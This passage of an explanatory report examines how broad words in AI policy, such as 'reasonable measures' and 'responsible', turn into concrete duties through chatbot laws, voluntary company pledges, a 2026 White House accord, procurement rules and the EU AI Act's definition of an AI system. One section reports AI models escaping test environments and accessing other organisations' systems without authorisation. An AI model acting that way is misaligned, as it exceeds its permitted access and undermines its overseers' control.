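# Vague language in AI policy and the specific obligations it has become

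## What is vague language in AI policy, and why is it used?

Laws and policies on artificial intelligence (AI) often set duties in broad words. A company may have to act "responsibly", take "reasonable" measures, keep "appropriate" records or give people "meaningful" information. Someone must later decide what these words require in practice, and the answer can be very exact. For example, Maine and California both have laws meant to let people know when they are chatting with a machine. Maine requires a business to disclose that its chatbot is an AI if a reasonable consumer could mistake it for a person. The statute does not specify when or how often during the conversation the business must do this, according to Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*. The California Legislature's *CA SB243*, a 2025 law, covers companion chatbots, which are built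 to keep up a relationship with the user. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must show a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that it is time for a break.

The next paragraph of the same California law requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors. An operator might filter every image, train the model to refuse, or switch images off for children, and the paragraph doesn't specify which. Courts and regulators settle what this open-ended duty requires when they apply it, whereas the three-hour reminder is a specific rule whose content the legislature fixed in advance. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado* reports that California's legislators have since added requirements for documented risk assessments, age checks and a published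 child safety policy for companion chatbots available to children.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and delegation

A broad phrase can leave people unsure for several different reasons, which call for different cures.

A word is vague when it has borderline cases, as "reasonable" does in "reasonable measures against explicit images". An operator that does nothing has not taken reasonable measures, and one that tests its filter every week and repairs each failure almost certainly has. A filter that catches nine explicit images in ten is a borderline case. The dictionary definition of "reasonable" doesn't determine whether that is enough, so someone has to set a threshold.

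A word is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. In the United States, "regulation" usually means a set of rules that an agency writes under a statute, but an EU Regulation, such as the EU AI Act, is itself legislation passed by the European Parliament and the Council. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) gives the example of an instruction to "minimize harm", which might cover only physical harm or also emotional and reputational harm. A drafter can remove the ambiguity by choosing one meaning, but the instruction may still be vague about, for example, how much emotional harm is acceptable.

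Legislators can use vague language to delegate decisions to others. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) singles out an example from Oregon's law on companion chatbots. Providers must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to work out what the chatbot does when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after being pointed to a crisis line. Oregon's legislators could therefore rely on clinicians' views of suicide prevention without forming their own. Vague words can also delegate decisions when nobody planned it. If no agency defines "reasonable", the judge who hears the first case has to define it.

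### Rules and standards

Legal scholars call this choice "rules versus standards". A "standard" here is an open-ended duty, such as the duty to take reasonable care, meaning the care that a prudent person or firm would take in the circumstances. It is different from a technical standard, which is a document from a standards body that sets out methods, tests or measurements.

*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow, is the central economic account, and it distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards. Either can be simple or complicated. A rule can run to forty pages of tables, and a judge applying a standard can look at one crude factor.

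Lawmakers must work out what people ought to do before they write a rule, so rules usually take more work to create than standards. Standards take more work to use, because each person who wants to comply has to interpret them, and so does each court.

Suppose a specific rule costs 100 to write and 1 per case to apply, while an open-ended duty costs 10 to write and 5 per case to apply. The break-even point is the extra cost of drafting the rule divided by the saving per case, which here is 90 / 4 = 22.5, so the rule is cheaper overall from the 23rd case on. Speed limits are rules because millions of drivers face much the same situation every day. Where situations are rare and differ a lot from one another, the savings may never cover the extra drafting cost.

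These numbers are invented, and a fast-moving technology would change them. Suppose lawmakers have to rewrite the rule after every 20 cases because it has gone out of date. Each batch of 20 then costs 120 under the rule and 100 under the open-ended duty (plus the 10 for drafting it, paid once), so the rule never becomes cheaper overall. Court rulings can also lower the cost of the duty. The firms in the first few cases pay for the litigation, but if those judgments make it clear what "reasonable" means, later cases cost much less than 5 and the duty works almost like a rule, though nobody drafted one.

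Kaplow also argues that when people can easily learn how a rule applies to their plans, they are more likely to comply with it than with a standard whose content is decided only after they act. A small chatbot company that must do something "every three hours" can set a timer, but if it must take "reasonable measures", it may spend far too much or far too little.

A rule fits some cases poorly. A child who logs off after two hours and fifty minutes every evening never gets California's reminder to take a break, and a seventeen-year-old who programs chatbots for fun gets it anyway. Lawyers call the rule under-inclusive in the first case and over-inclusive in the second.

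### Why lawmakers choose broad words

One reason for vague language is that it helps opponents agree. If a statute can be read in more than one way, each legislator can vote for the reading they prefer, as He and colleagues explain. A legislator who thinks "reasonable measures" means strict filtering and one who thinks it means a warning label can both support the bill. They leave their disagreement for an agency or a court to resolve.

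Another reason for vague language is ignorance about what works. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note in *From Principles to Rules* that when nobody yet knows which behavior would be adequate, lawmakers can still write a principle but cannot write a good rule. A principle also leaves companies to work out what is adequate, and they are more likely to have the expertise and may find better methods.

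Policymakers also use vague language because they fear that specific rules will go out of date. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason policymakers around the world rely on abstract requirements for AI, since the systems develop quickly and behave in ways that nobody explicitly programmed. For example, a sample rule in Schuett and colleagues' chapter would require developers to fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model using people's ratings of answers. By 2024, research suggested that a different technique might be better at making models refuse harmful requests, but a statute containing that rule would still have required the older method.

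Exact wording also invites gaming. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which cars passed the official emissions test but polluted far more on the road. The people who draft exact wording may also have products to protect. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies are trying to write state chatbot safety rules in ways that exempt some of their key products. A precise definition can create such an exemption at least as well as a vague one, so precise wording does not always serve the public better than vague wording.

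Broad words cause problems for both developers, who make AI systems, and deployers, who use them on or for other people, as a bank does when it screens loan applications with software it has bought. Neither can test a product against the word "appropriate". Deckenbrunnen and colleagues cite a growing number of studies and surveys in which legal uncertainty leads firms to hesitate over investments, prepare unevenly and manage risk differently from one another. Auditors have the same trouble because they must check systems against requirements that nobody has made measurable.

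When a law states a general principle instead of a specific rule, cautious firms tend to do more than it requires and risk-tolerant firms less. A regulator who objects must argue each case separately, which is expensive and leaves room for arbitrary decisions. If a law is too vague, a US court can strike it down as void for vagueness.

A study by He and colleagues measured one of these problems, inconsistency, in how AI models apply written rules. Some developers train AI models by having a model judge answers against a written principle, such as choosing the response that is "less risky for humanity in the long run", and using those judgments in later training. The researchers took 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and had a panel of AI models judge compliance with given rules. They measured disagreement as entropy, which for a yes-or-no verdict is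 0 when every judge agrees, about 0.47 when the panel splits nine to one, and 1 when it splits evenly. Entropy fell significantly when the researchers rewrote the rules that had caused disagreement, much as an agency clarifies a statute, and also when they gave the judges instructions on how to interpret the rules.

The judges were AI models, so the result may not carry over to courts. Agreement also doesn't make a reading right, since ten judges can all choose one that no drafter intended. But the result is fairly direct evidence that some disagreement comes from the wording and that redrafting can remove it.

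### From declaration to audit

Between a broad word in a declaration and a test on an engineer's screen there are usually several documents, each with different authors.

| Document | Who fills in the content | What it usually adds | Must firms follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Governments, sometimes with companies | A shared aim | No |
| Statute | Legislators | Duties, penalties and a definition of who is covered | Yes |
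| Regulation (in the US sense) | An agency or attorney general; in the EU, the European Commission | Factors, deadlines, thresholds, forms | Yes |
| Technical standard | A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | Methods, tests, measurements | Usually no |
| Company document | The developer or deployer | Its own procedures and limits | Only where a law or contract makes it binding |
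| Audit | The firm's own auditors or outside ones | A judgment on whether practice matches the documents | Depends on who ordered it |

Colorado is using regulation to clarify a vague requirement in its Chatbot Safety Act. The act requires providers to take "reasonable measures" to keep a chatbot from giving minors responses that simulate emotional dependence or isolation from real-world support. On August 11, 2026, Colorado's attorney general proposed rules on what this means, although the act did not require any. According to Tobey and colleagues, the attorney general would consider which safeguards were available, how well they work, and whether the provider tested its product, monitored it, fixed problems and kept records of doing so. The public had until October 26 to comment.

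Schuett and colleagues write that requirements lower in the hierarchy of law are always more specific than the ones they build on. Colorado's proposed factors are only modestly more specific. A provider can learn from them what evidence to keep, but not how many bad responses in ten thousand are too many, so its duty is better described but still open-ended. Twelve states have passed companion chatbot laws, ten of them with extra duties toward minors that mostly rest on "reasonable measures" or similar wording. None of the other eleven states has comparable guidance, so Tobey and colleagues expect that regulators and courts elsewhere may look to Colorado's final text.

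In practice, rules also don't always follow the order in the table. California's legislators wrote their three-hour interval directly into the statute, without relying on an agency or standards body. In the EU, lawmakers set general requirements in the AI Act and left much of the detail to harmonised standards, which are technical standards that firms can follow to be presumed compliant. But the standards bodies were slow. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues describe the lack of sector-specific standards as a critical gap, because without them firms have to translate the statute into software tests themselves.

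Lawmakers can also learn from the firms they regulate. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues describe this process using Coleman's bathtub, a sociological model named for the shape of its diagram. The law leads firms to change how they build and test their systems, and intermediary bodies collect what the firms have learned and pass it to the people who can amend the law. This can happen in a regulatory sandbox, where a developer tries out a system under a regulator's supervision. On this view, some legal uncertainty is useful because it gives engineers, regulators and standards bodies room to work out together what a requirement should mean, and fixing the details too early would cut that work short.

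The argument is reasonable but theoretical. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues want uncertainty kept "within reasonable bounds," which is also a broad phrase, and a small company that cannot afford to wait for the learning to finish may disagree with them.

### How specific should a requirement be?

*From Principles to Rules* has the most developed method for choosing between principles and rules. Schuett and colleagues designed it for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Lawmakers often identify these models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The method uses a scale from principles to rules and places each requirement on it separately for legislation, regulation and voluntary technical standards. Schuett and colleagues use four questions to set an upper limit on how specific a requirement should be, and four more to decide who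 should write the details.

A legal requirement to test AI models for dangerous capabilities can be broad or specific. In these tests, a developer checks before releasing a model whether, for example, people could misuse it or it could manipulate them. The broadest requirement would be to use "adequate" testing methods. A more specific version would name the types of capability to test for, involve independent testers, and require the developer to consider the results when deciding whether to release the model. The most specific version would prescribe the whole test procedure.

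There are three reasons to favor broad wording. First, the risk is poorly understood, since dangerous capabilities can appear in training without anyone intending or predicting them. Second, it is not very clear what behavior would reduce the risk. Schuett and colleagues call testing more art than science, and the hardest part is elicitation, which means using better prompts, extra tools or further training to get a model to show everything it can do. If the law prescribed a test in detail but the test elicited badly, a dangerous model would look safe. Third, Schuett and colleagues think legal certainty matters less than usual here, because a handful of wealthy companies build these models and can cope with some doubt.

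Finally, Schuett and colleagues think the companies' incentives do not match the public interest, because competition pushes developers to spend too little on safety. Such a mismatch would normally call for a specific rule or close supervision. But they admit it is unclear whether it favors rules or principles here, since a company that cannot be trusted to interpret a principle honestly may also look for loopholes in a rule.

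To decide who should fill in the details, Schuett and colleagues ask who has the expertise and information, how often the requirement will need updating, whose incentives fit the goal, and whether those higher up can oversee those below. Developers know their own models best, including which elicitation techniques work on them. Testing methods change quickly, and standards bodies that work by consensus can be slow. So they would keep the requirement fairly abstract at all three levels, let developers design the tests, and have regulators and outside experts watch closely. They are substantially uncertain about the exact placements.

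Kaplow's arithmetic supports the same conclusion. If five developers each release two frontier models a year, the 23rd case arrives in the third year. By then, a test procedure written at the start would probably be obsolete. The result looks different for chatbot reminders, because thousands of products might need the same reminder.

The proposal is weakest on supervision, because the company that designs the test also profits from passing it. It depends on an assumption that Schuett and colleagues state openly, that regulators can judge whether a company's practices are adequate more easily than they can write detailed rules themselves. This is plausible, just as judging a bridge design is easier than producing one, but both tasks require engineers. A regulator without enough experts could not tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one, and the open-ended duty would then amount to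 self-regulation. Schuett and colleagues therefore ask governments to build expertise urgently, and accept that anyone who rejects their assumptions might reasonably prefer stricter rules.

Applying the same method to reporting, Schuett and colleagues would make duties quite specific from the start, because governments already know roughly what they want to learn about a model, developers already publish summaries of their models, and companies have commercial reasons to hold information back. For most other practices, they expect rules to become more specific as good methods emerge. US nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began with detailed requirements for power plants and shifted toward principles from the 1990s, because the requirements had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island and had come to seem too burdensome. But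 nuclear regulators started with more expertise than the industry because the US military had developed the technology first, whereas AI companies have had most of the expertise in their field from the beginning.

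## What have pledges of "responsible" AI committed anyone to do?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental principles on AI in May 2019. Forty-two countries endorsed what the OECD called "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". Under the principles, AI systems should "function appropriately" and pose no unreasonable safety risk, and the people who build and run them should give others "meaningful information, appropriate to the context".

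OECD recommendations are not legally binding, and governments endorse them, so a company that ignores the principles hasn't broken any promise of its own. It would be hard to prove that a system had failed to "function appropriately" without agreeing on what it was for. The easiest item to check is that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system. Maine and California have since put that aim into their chatbot laws, and California also requires that minors be reminded at least every three hours.

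When the OECD revised its AI principles in 2024, it added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing "undue harm". An engineer can test whether a shutdown procedure works, but the operator still has to judge when harm is undue.

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They agreed that companies developing frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety of these AI systems". They named safety testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures" as ways to meet this responsibility, but set no minimum amount of testing. The signatories' firmest promise was to meet again in 2024, which they did in Seoul that May.

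Some of the governments and companies at Bletchley also backed a more concrete plan for governments to help test new models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI and Meta had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute access to their next models. Later that year, the UK institute and its US counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results. The plan gave no date or list of models, so it is hard to say whether the companies were late.

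### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Because each company had made the pledges itself, outsiders could at least ask whether it had kept them, though how much they could find out varied a lot.

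| Commitment (2023) | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Have staff and outsiders attack models to find dangers ("red-teaming") | Whether the company names its outside testers and publishes their findings |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | Whether the company belongs to a body set up for this |
| Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Very little, unless the company describes its security |
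| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Whether a bounty program exists and covers AI models |
| Help users recognize AI-generated sound and images | Whether the files carry a watermark or a label of origin |
| Publish a report on each significant new model | Whether the report exists, and when it appeared |
| Prioritize research on risks to society | Whether the company publishes such research, though not what it gave up to do so |
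| Build AI that helps with "society's greatest challenges" | Almost nothing |

The commitments about particular models covered only generative models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" meant July 2023, nearly every major model released since would be covered. If it meant the time of each model's release, a company that always stays slightly behind its rivals may never have a covered model. The companies also said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

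Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish its own safety framework, describing which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework had to include thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Each company also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

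That is much stronger than anything in the 2023 commitments, although each company sets its own thresholds. The Seoul text also set a deadline, the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, when anyone could check whether a company had published its framework. Other parts were far looser. Companies had to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments and academics were involved in assessing the risks, so a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so.

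### Did the companies keep their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric to score all sixteen companies on the eight 2023 commitments, based only on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

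A zero here means that a company published nothing that would earn a point, not that it leaves its weights unguarded. Companies have some reason to keep quiet about security, but they can say that they restrict access or hire outside security testers without helping anyone steal the weights. The scores measure how far the public can verify the promises, and Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their public commitments. The White House never said what would count as keeping a promise, so the researchers had to decide, and stricter graders could have given lower scores for the same evidence.

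*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published by then against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. Scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The low scores don't show that any company broke the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to publish a framework but not to meet the norms of those industries.

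Elon Musk's company xAI signed the Seoul commitments but was late in meeting them, for which they set no penalty. It published a draft framework in time for the Paris summit, but the draft applied only to models not yet in development. xAI said it would release a revised version within three months. TechCrunch reported in May 2025 that xAI had missed that deadline, and the company published its framework that August.

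A dispute over Google's commitments was about what counts as a release. In March 2025 the company made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public without a safety report, and told TechCrunch that the model was still "experimental". A short report followed about three weeks later. That August, according to *Time*, sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, while Google maintained that it was meeting them. In the 2023 commitments, companies had promised reports for "all new significant model public releases", but no one had defined a public release or said how soon the report was due. A rule such as "publish the report before anyone outside the company can use the model" would have settled the dispute.

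### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. In an order signed the same day, he replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the document's own title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

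Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. The White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026. Amazon and Microsoft were among the first to sign in 2023 but are not among the six.

The signatories began by declaring that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The OECD had used "responsible" to describe good conduct, whereas here the word settles who has the job. They then agreed that each company developing frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

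1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
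3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same question.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work, receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and committed to the steps whether or not that happens.

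The words about hacking are the most concrete in the text, and recent incidents prompted them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

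The weakest words are "operating as intended", because the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company's only control against biological misuse is a filter that blocks a list of 50 phrases. An auditor could confirm that the filter blocks all 50 and is therefore operating as intended, even though a user could get around it by rewording the question. To find the control inadequate, the auditor would need a standard other than the company's own design.

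The companies set no dates in September. On December 3 they met members of the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, and agreed on five deadlines. Reuters reported the terms in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post), and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

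| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How large it must be, and whether it can stop a release |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see, and when the audit must end |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How far away the dates in the roadmap may be |
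| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | What the minimum is, and whether all six companies share it |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether a company that misses the date has broken its promise, since it agreed only to "aim" |

The Accord's deadlines are easy to check. On January 1 a reporter can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company without one has missed the deadline. The quality of the auditors' work is much harder to judge. The companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor hired in December may have only the company's own plans to audit against. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings. In that respect the Accord is weaker than the 2023 commitments,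 under which companies were to publish a report on each significant model.

In September, the companies agreed to stop models from accessing systems in "unintended" ways, but the White House's December statement refers to "unexpected ways". Nobody has said that the change was deliberate, but an auditor would need to know which word to apply. If a company's tests show that a model breaks out of its test environment in one run out of a hundred, the next breakout is still unintended, but the company can hardly call it unexpected.

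A company that misses a date faces no penalty under the Accord (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the companies took on no new regulatory requirements. The most likely consequences are embarrassment and perhaps a harder conversation with the administration.

A false claim would carry more legal risk than a missed deadline. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and its chairman helps lead the task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). If a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its models when none had, the FTC could treat that as deception. A company that admitted missing a deadline would be much harder to pursue.

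### How a policy statement became a contract term

The federal government can also attach consequences to broad words as a customer. In July 2025 Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under the order, agencies may buy large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, only if the models follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

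People have long disagreed about what counts as objective or neutral, and contracting officers can't resolve that disagreement before buying a model. The executive order therefore let vendors meet the neutrality principle partly through disclosure, for example by handing over a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives it. In December 2025, the White House budget office set out the details in memorandum M-26-04, which gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

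Under the memorandum, a vendor selling a large language model to an agency must supply at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what users may and may not do with the product
- a model, system or data card, meaning a summary of how the developer built and tested the product and where it falls short
- resources that help users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles

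An agency can ask for more, including details of the model's training, system prompt and content filters, the results of bias tests, and any changes another company made before resale. The budget office told agencies not to demand model weights or similarly sensitive technical data if they can avoid it.

A vendor can be fairly sure what paperwork "truth-seeking" requires, but much less sure which answers would violate it, because the memorandum sets no passing score for neutrality. Developers have built their own tests. Anthropic (2025), in *Measuring political bias in Claude*, gave models pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as one to argue for a Democratic policy and one to argue for the Republican alternative, and checked whether the two answers were equally helpful. Its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model scored 94% for even-handedness and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89%. OpenAI (2025),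 in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, looked for signs such as a model stating political opinions as its own, and estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT answers showed any political bias. Both companies could offer their results to an agency as evidence of neutrality, but the agency couldn't directly compare them because the tests measure different things.

Unlike the Accord, the executive order has a financial penalty. Agencies must require compliance with the principles in their contracts. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor violated the principles and did not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the vendor pays the cost of shutting the system down. The principles are at least as vague as anything in the Seoul commitments, but vendors have more reason to worry about them because a dissatisfied customer can invoke them. The vague wording also gives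 officials a good deal of discretion. An agency that dislikes a model's answers on a contested subject can call them untruthful, and the vendor would have to argue about the meaning of "objectivity" while its contract was at risk.

### Are voluntary pledges empty?

Critics can point out that pledges changed little between 2023 and 2026. Companies promised the Biden White House in 2023 that outsiders would test their models, and promised the Trump White House in 2026 that they would hire outside auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI made both promises. In between, the average signatory could publicly document only about half of what it had pledged, and xAI missed its own deadline for a revised framework without legal consequences. Companies also help word the pledges and have little reason to sign a commitment they expect to break, so the firmest wording tends to describe things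 they already do or can easily start.

Pledges may do harm by taking the place of law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the Accord as making industry self-regulation Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, speaking at the launch, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump's adviser David Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, but Amodei, a signatory, told reporters that the Accord was only "a start".

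Defenders reply that the pledges gave legislators something to copy. Three months after the first companies promised to red-team their models, President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their red-team results to the government. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 closely resembles the 2023 promise to help users recognize AI-generated content. It requires large providers to embed a hidden label in the images, video and audio their systems generate, and to offer a free tool for detecting it. State frontier laws made the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul a legal requirement, and the EU included them in its code of practice for the most capable models.

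The reply is convincing for only some promises. Lawmakers took up the ones that produced a document, a label or a test result, because an official can ask to see it. No legislature has made companies prove that they are helping with society's greatest challenges. It is hard to know how much the pledges contributed, since lawmakers worried about deepfakes would probably have thought of labels anyway. But a dozen companies had already written safety frameworks by the time California's legislators required them, which made it difficult for the industry to argue that writing one was impossible.

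A duty copied from a pledge into an executive order can also be revoked. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which ended the duty to report red-team results. The 2023 commitments could not be revoked this way, but nobody could enforce them. If Congress ever codifies the Accord, it could copy the duty to hire an auditor almost word for word. It would still have to decide who counts as independent, what the auditor may inspect and what "operating as intended" means. By then, the six companies will have been answering those questions for themselves.

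## What counts as an "AI system" in law?

Unlike a voluntary pledge, which binds whoever signs it, a statute has to describe what it covers clearly enough for anyone to recognize it. Most duties in the EU AI Act apply only to an "AI system". If a program meets that definition and someone uses it for one of the Act's high-risk purposes, a breach can bring a fine of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For prohibited practices the maximum is 7%, according to Data Protection Report, a legal blog. If the program falls outside the definition, these rules don't apply, even if a lender uses it to reject many loan applications.

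An official without a computing degree must be able to apply the definition, and two officials who inspect the same program should reach the same answer from evidence they can get. The definition also has to keep working as technology changes, which makes the other aims harder to meet. The European Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, came with a list of techniques that included machine learning, expert systems and "statistical approaches". An inspector could have checked a program against the list, but someone would have had to amend it whenever researchers invented a new technique. Lawmakers replaced the list with a general description.

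### The seven elements of Article 3(1)

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the description into seven elements.

| Wording in Article 3(1) | How the Commission reads it | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| "a machine-based system" | It runs on hardware and software, including quantum computers | People working with pen and paper |
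| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | It produces outputs with some independence from people | Systems that people operate entirely by hand |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | It can go on learning in use, but need not | Nothing |
| "for explicit or implicit objectives" | It has goals that developers coded or that observers can deduce | Almost nothing |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Developers built it with AI techniques | Most ordinary software |
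| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | These are the four broad kinds of output | Very little |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | It affects objects or digital spaces | Very little |

An AI system must have some autonomy, but the Commission requires little. A program that waits for a clerk to type in figures still has "some degree of independence of action" if it then works out the answer by itself. A spreadsheet formula would arguably meet this test, so whether software counts as an AI system depends mostly on whether it "infers".

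Engineers usually say a model infers when it runs, for example when a spam filter labels a new email. The Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" as also covering the stage at which developers build the system. A spam filter qualifies as an AI system if it learned from labeled emails which features signal spam. A filter that blocks every email containing the word "lottery" doesn't qualify, because a person wrote the whole rule.

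Most of this wording comes from the OECD. Its 2019 definition described a system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". In November 2023, a year after the launch of ChatGPT, the OECD included "content" among the outputs, replaced the human-defined objectives with "explicit or implicit" ones, and added the word "infers". The OECD mentions autonomy and adaptiveness only in a separate sentence about how AI systems differ from one another. EU legislators moved both into the definition itself, which made autonomy a condition for counting as an AI system.

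The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell thinks the OECD's revision made the definition worse. Mitchell's chapter in *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook of legal definitions from the policy group Aspen Digital, argues that "infer" suggests thinking to most readers. A traditional weather forecast, which a computer calculates from sensor readings and the equations of physics, seems to fit the definition, although few people would call it AI. Rule-based programs that people do call AI, such as the early chatbot ELIZA, don't obviously infer anything. *What are AI systems?* (Meinel, Baum and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that the EU's version of the phrase remains vague and ambiguous when applied to real examples.

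### What the Commission included and left out

The Commission published its guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. They are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Two families of techniques count as AI under the guidelines. One is machine learning, in all its main varieties: learning from labeled examples, from unlabeled data, or by trial and error. The other is the logic- and knowledge-based approach, in which experts encode facts and rules and the program reasons from them, as early systems for medical diagnosis did. The Commission then describes four kinds of system that can fall outside the definition:

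- systems that improve mathematical optimization, such as machine learning that speeds up part of a physics-based weather simulation
- basic data processing, such as sorting a customer database or charting sales by region
- classical heuristics, meaning rules of thumb for finding good-enough answers, such as a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions without having learned from data
- simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average

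Some of these examples are hard to reconcile. People wrote the rules in both the medical expert system and the chess program, yet only the first counts as AI. The Commission also lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that count, and looking ahead through chess moves is a search method. The blog Data Protection Report traces part of the trouble to recital 12, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act. The recital excludes systems based on rules defined solely by people, but includes systems that reason from knowledge that people have encoded. The blog's lawyers found no obvious logic in the examples. Other law firms had similar complaints. Matheson's *EU Commission publishes guidelines on definition of an AI system* calls it unclear when a system crosses from basic computation to AI, and Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition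 of an AI system* says the guidelines lack a practical approach that would let organizations assess their own position with certainty.

### The dispute over logistic regression

The question with the most money at stake is whether the definition covers two old statistical methods, linear and logistic regression. Linear regression estimates a quantity, such as the cost of a claim, from other known quantities. Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will default, and banks use it widely for credit scoring. Bertuzzi's *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (2025) reported that a disagreement between Commission departments over logistic regression had delayed the guidelines. When the guidelines came out a day later, Bertuzzi's *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*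 (2025) described logistic regression as excluded, as banks had requested.

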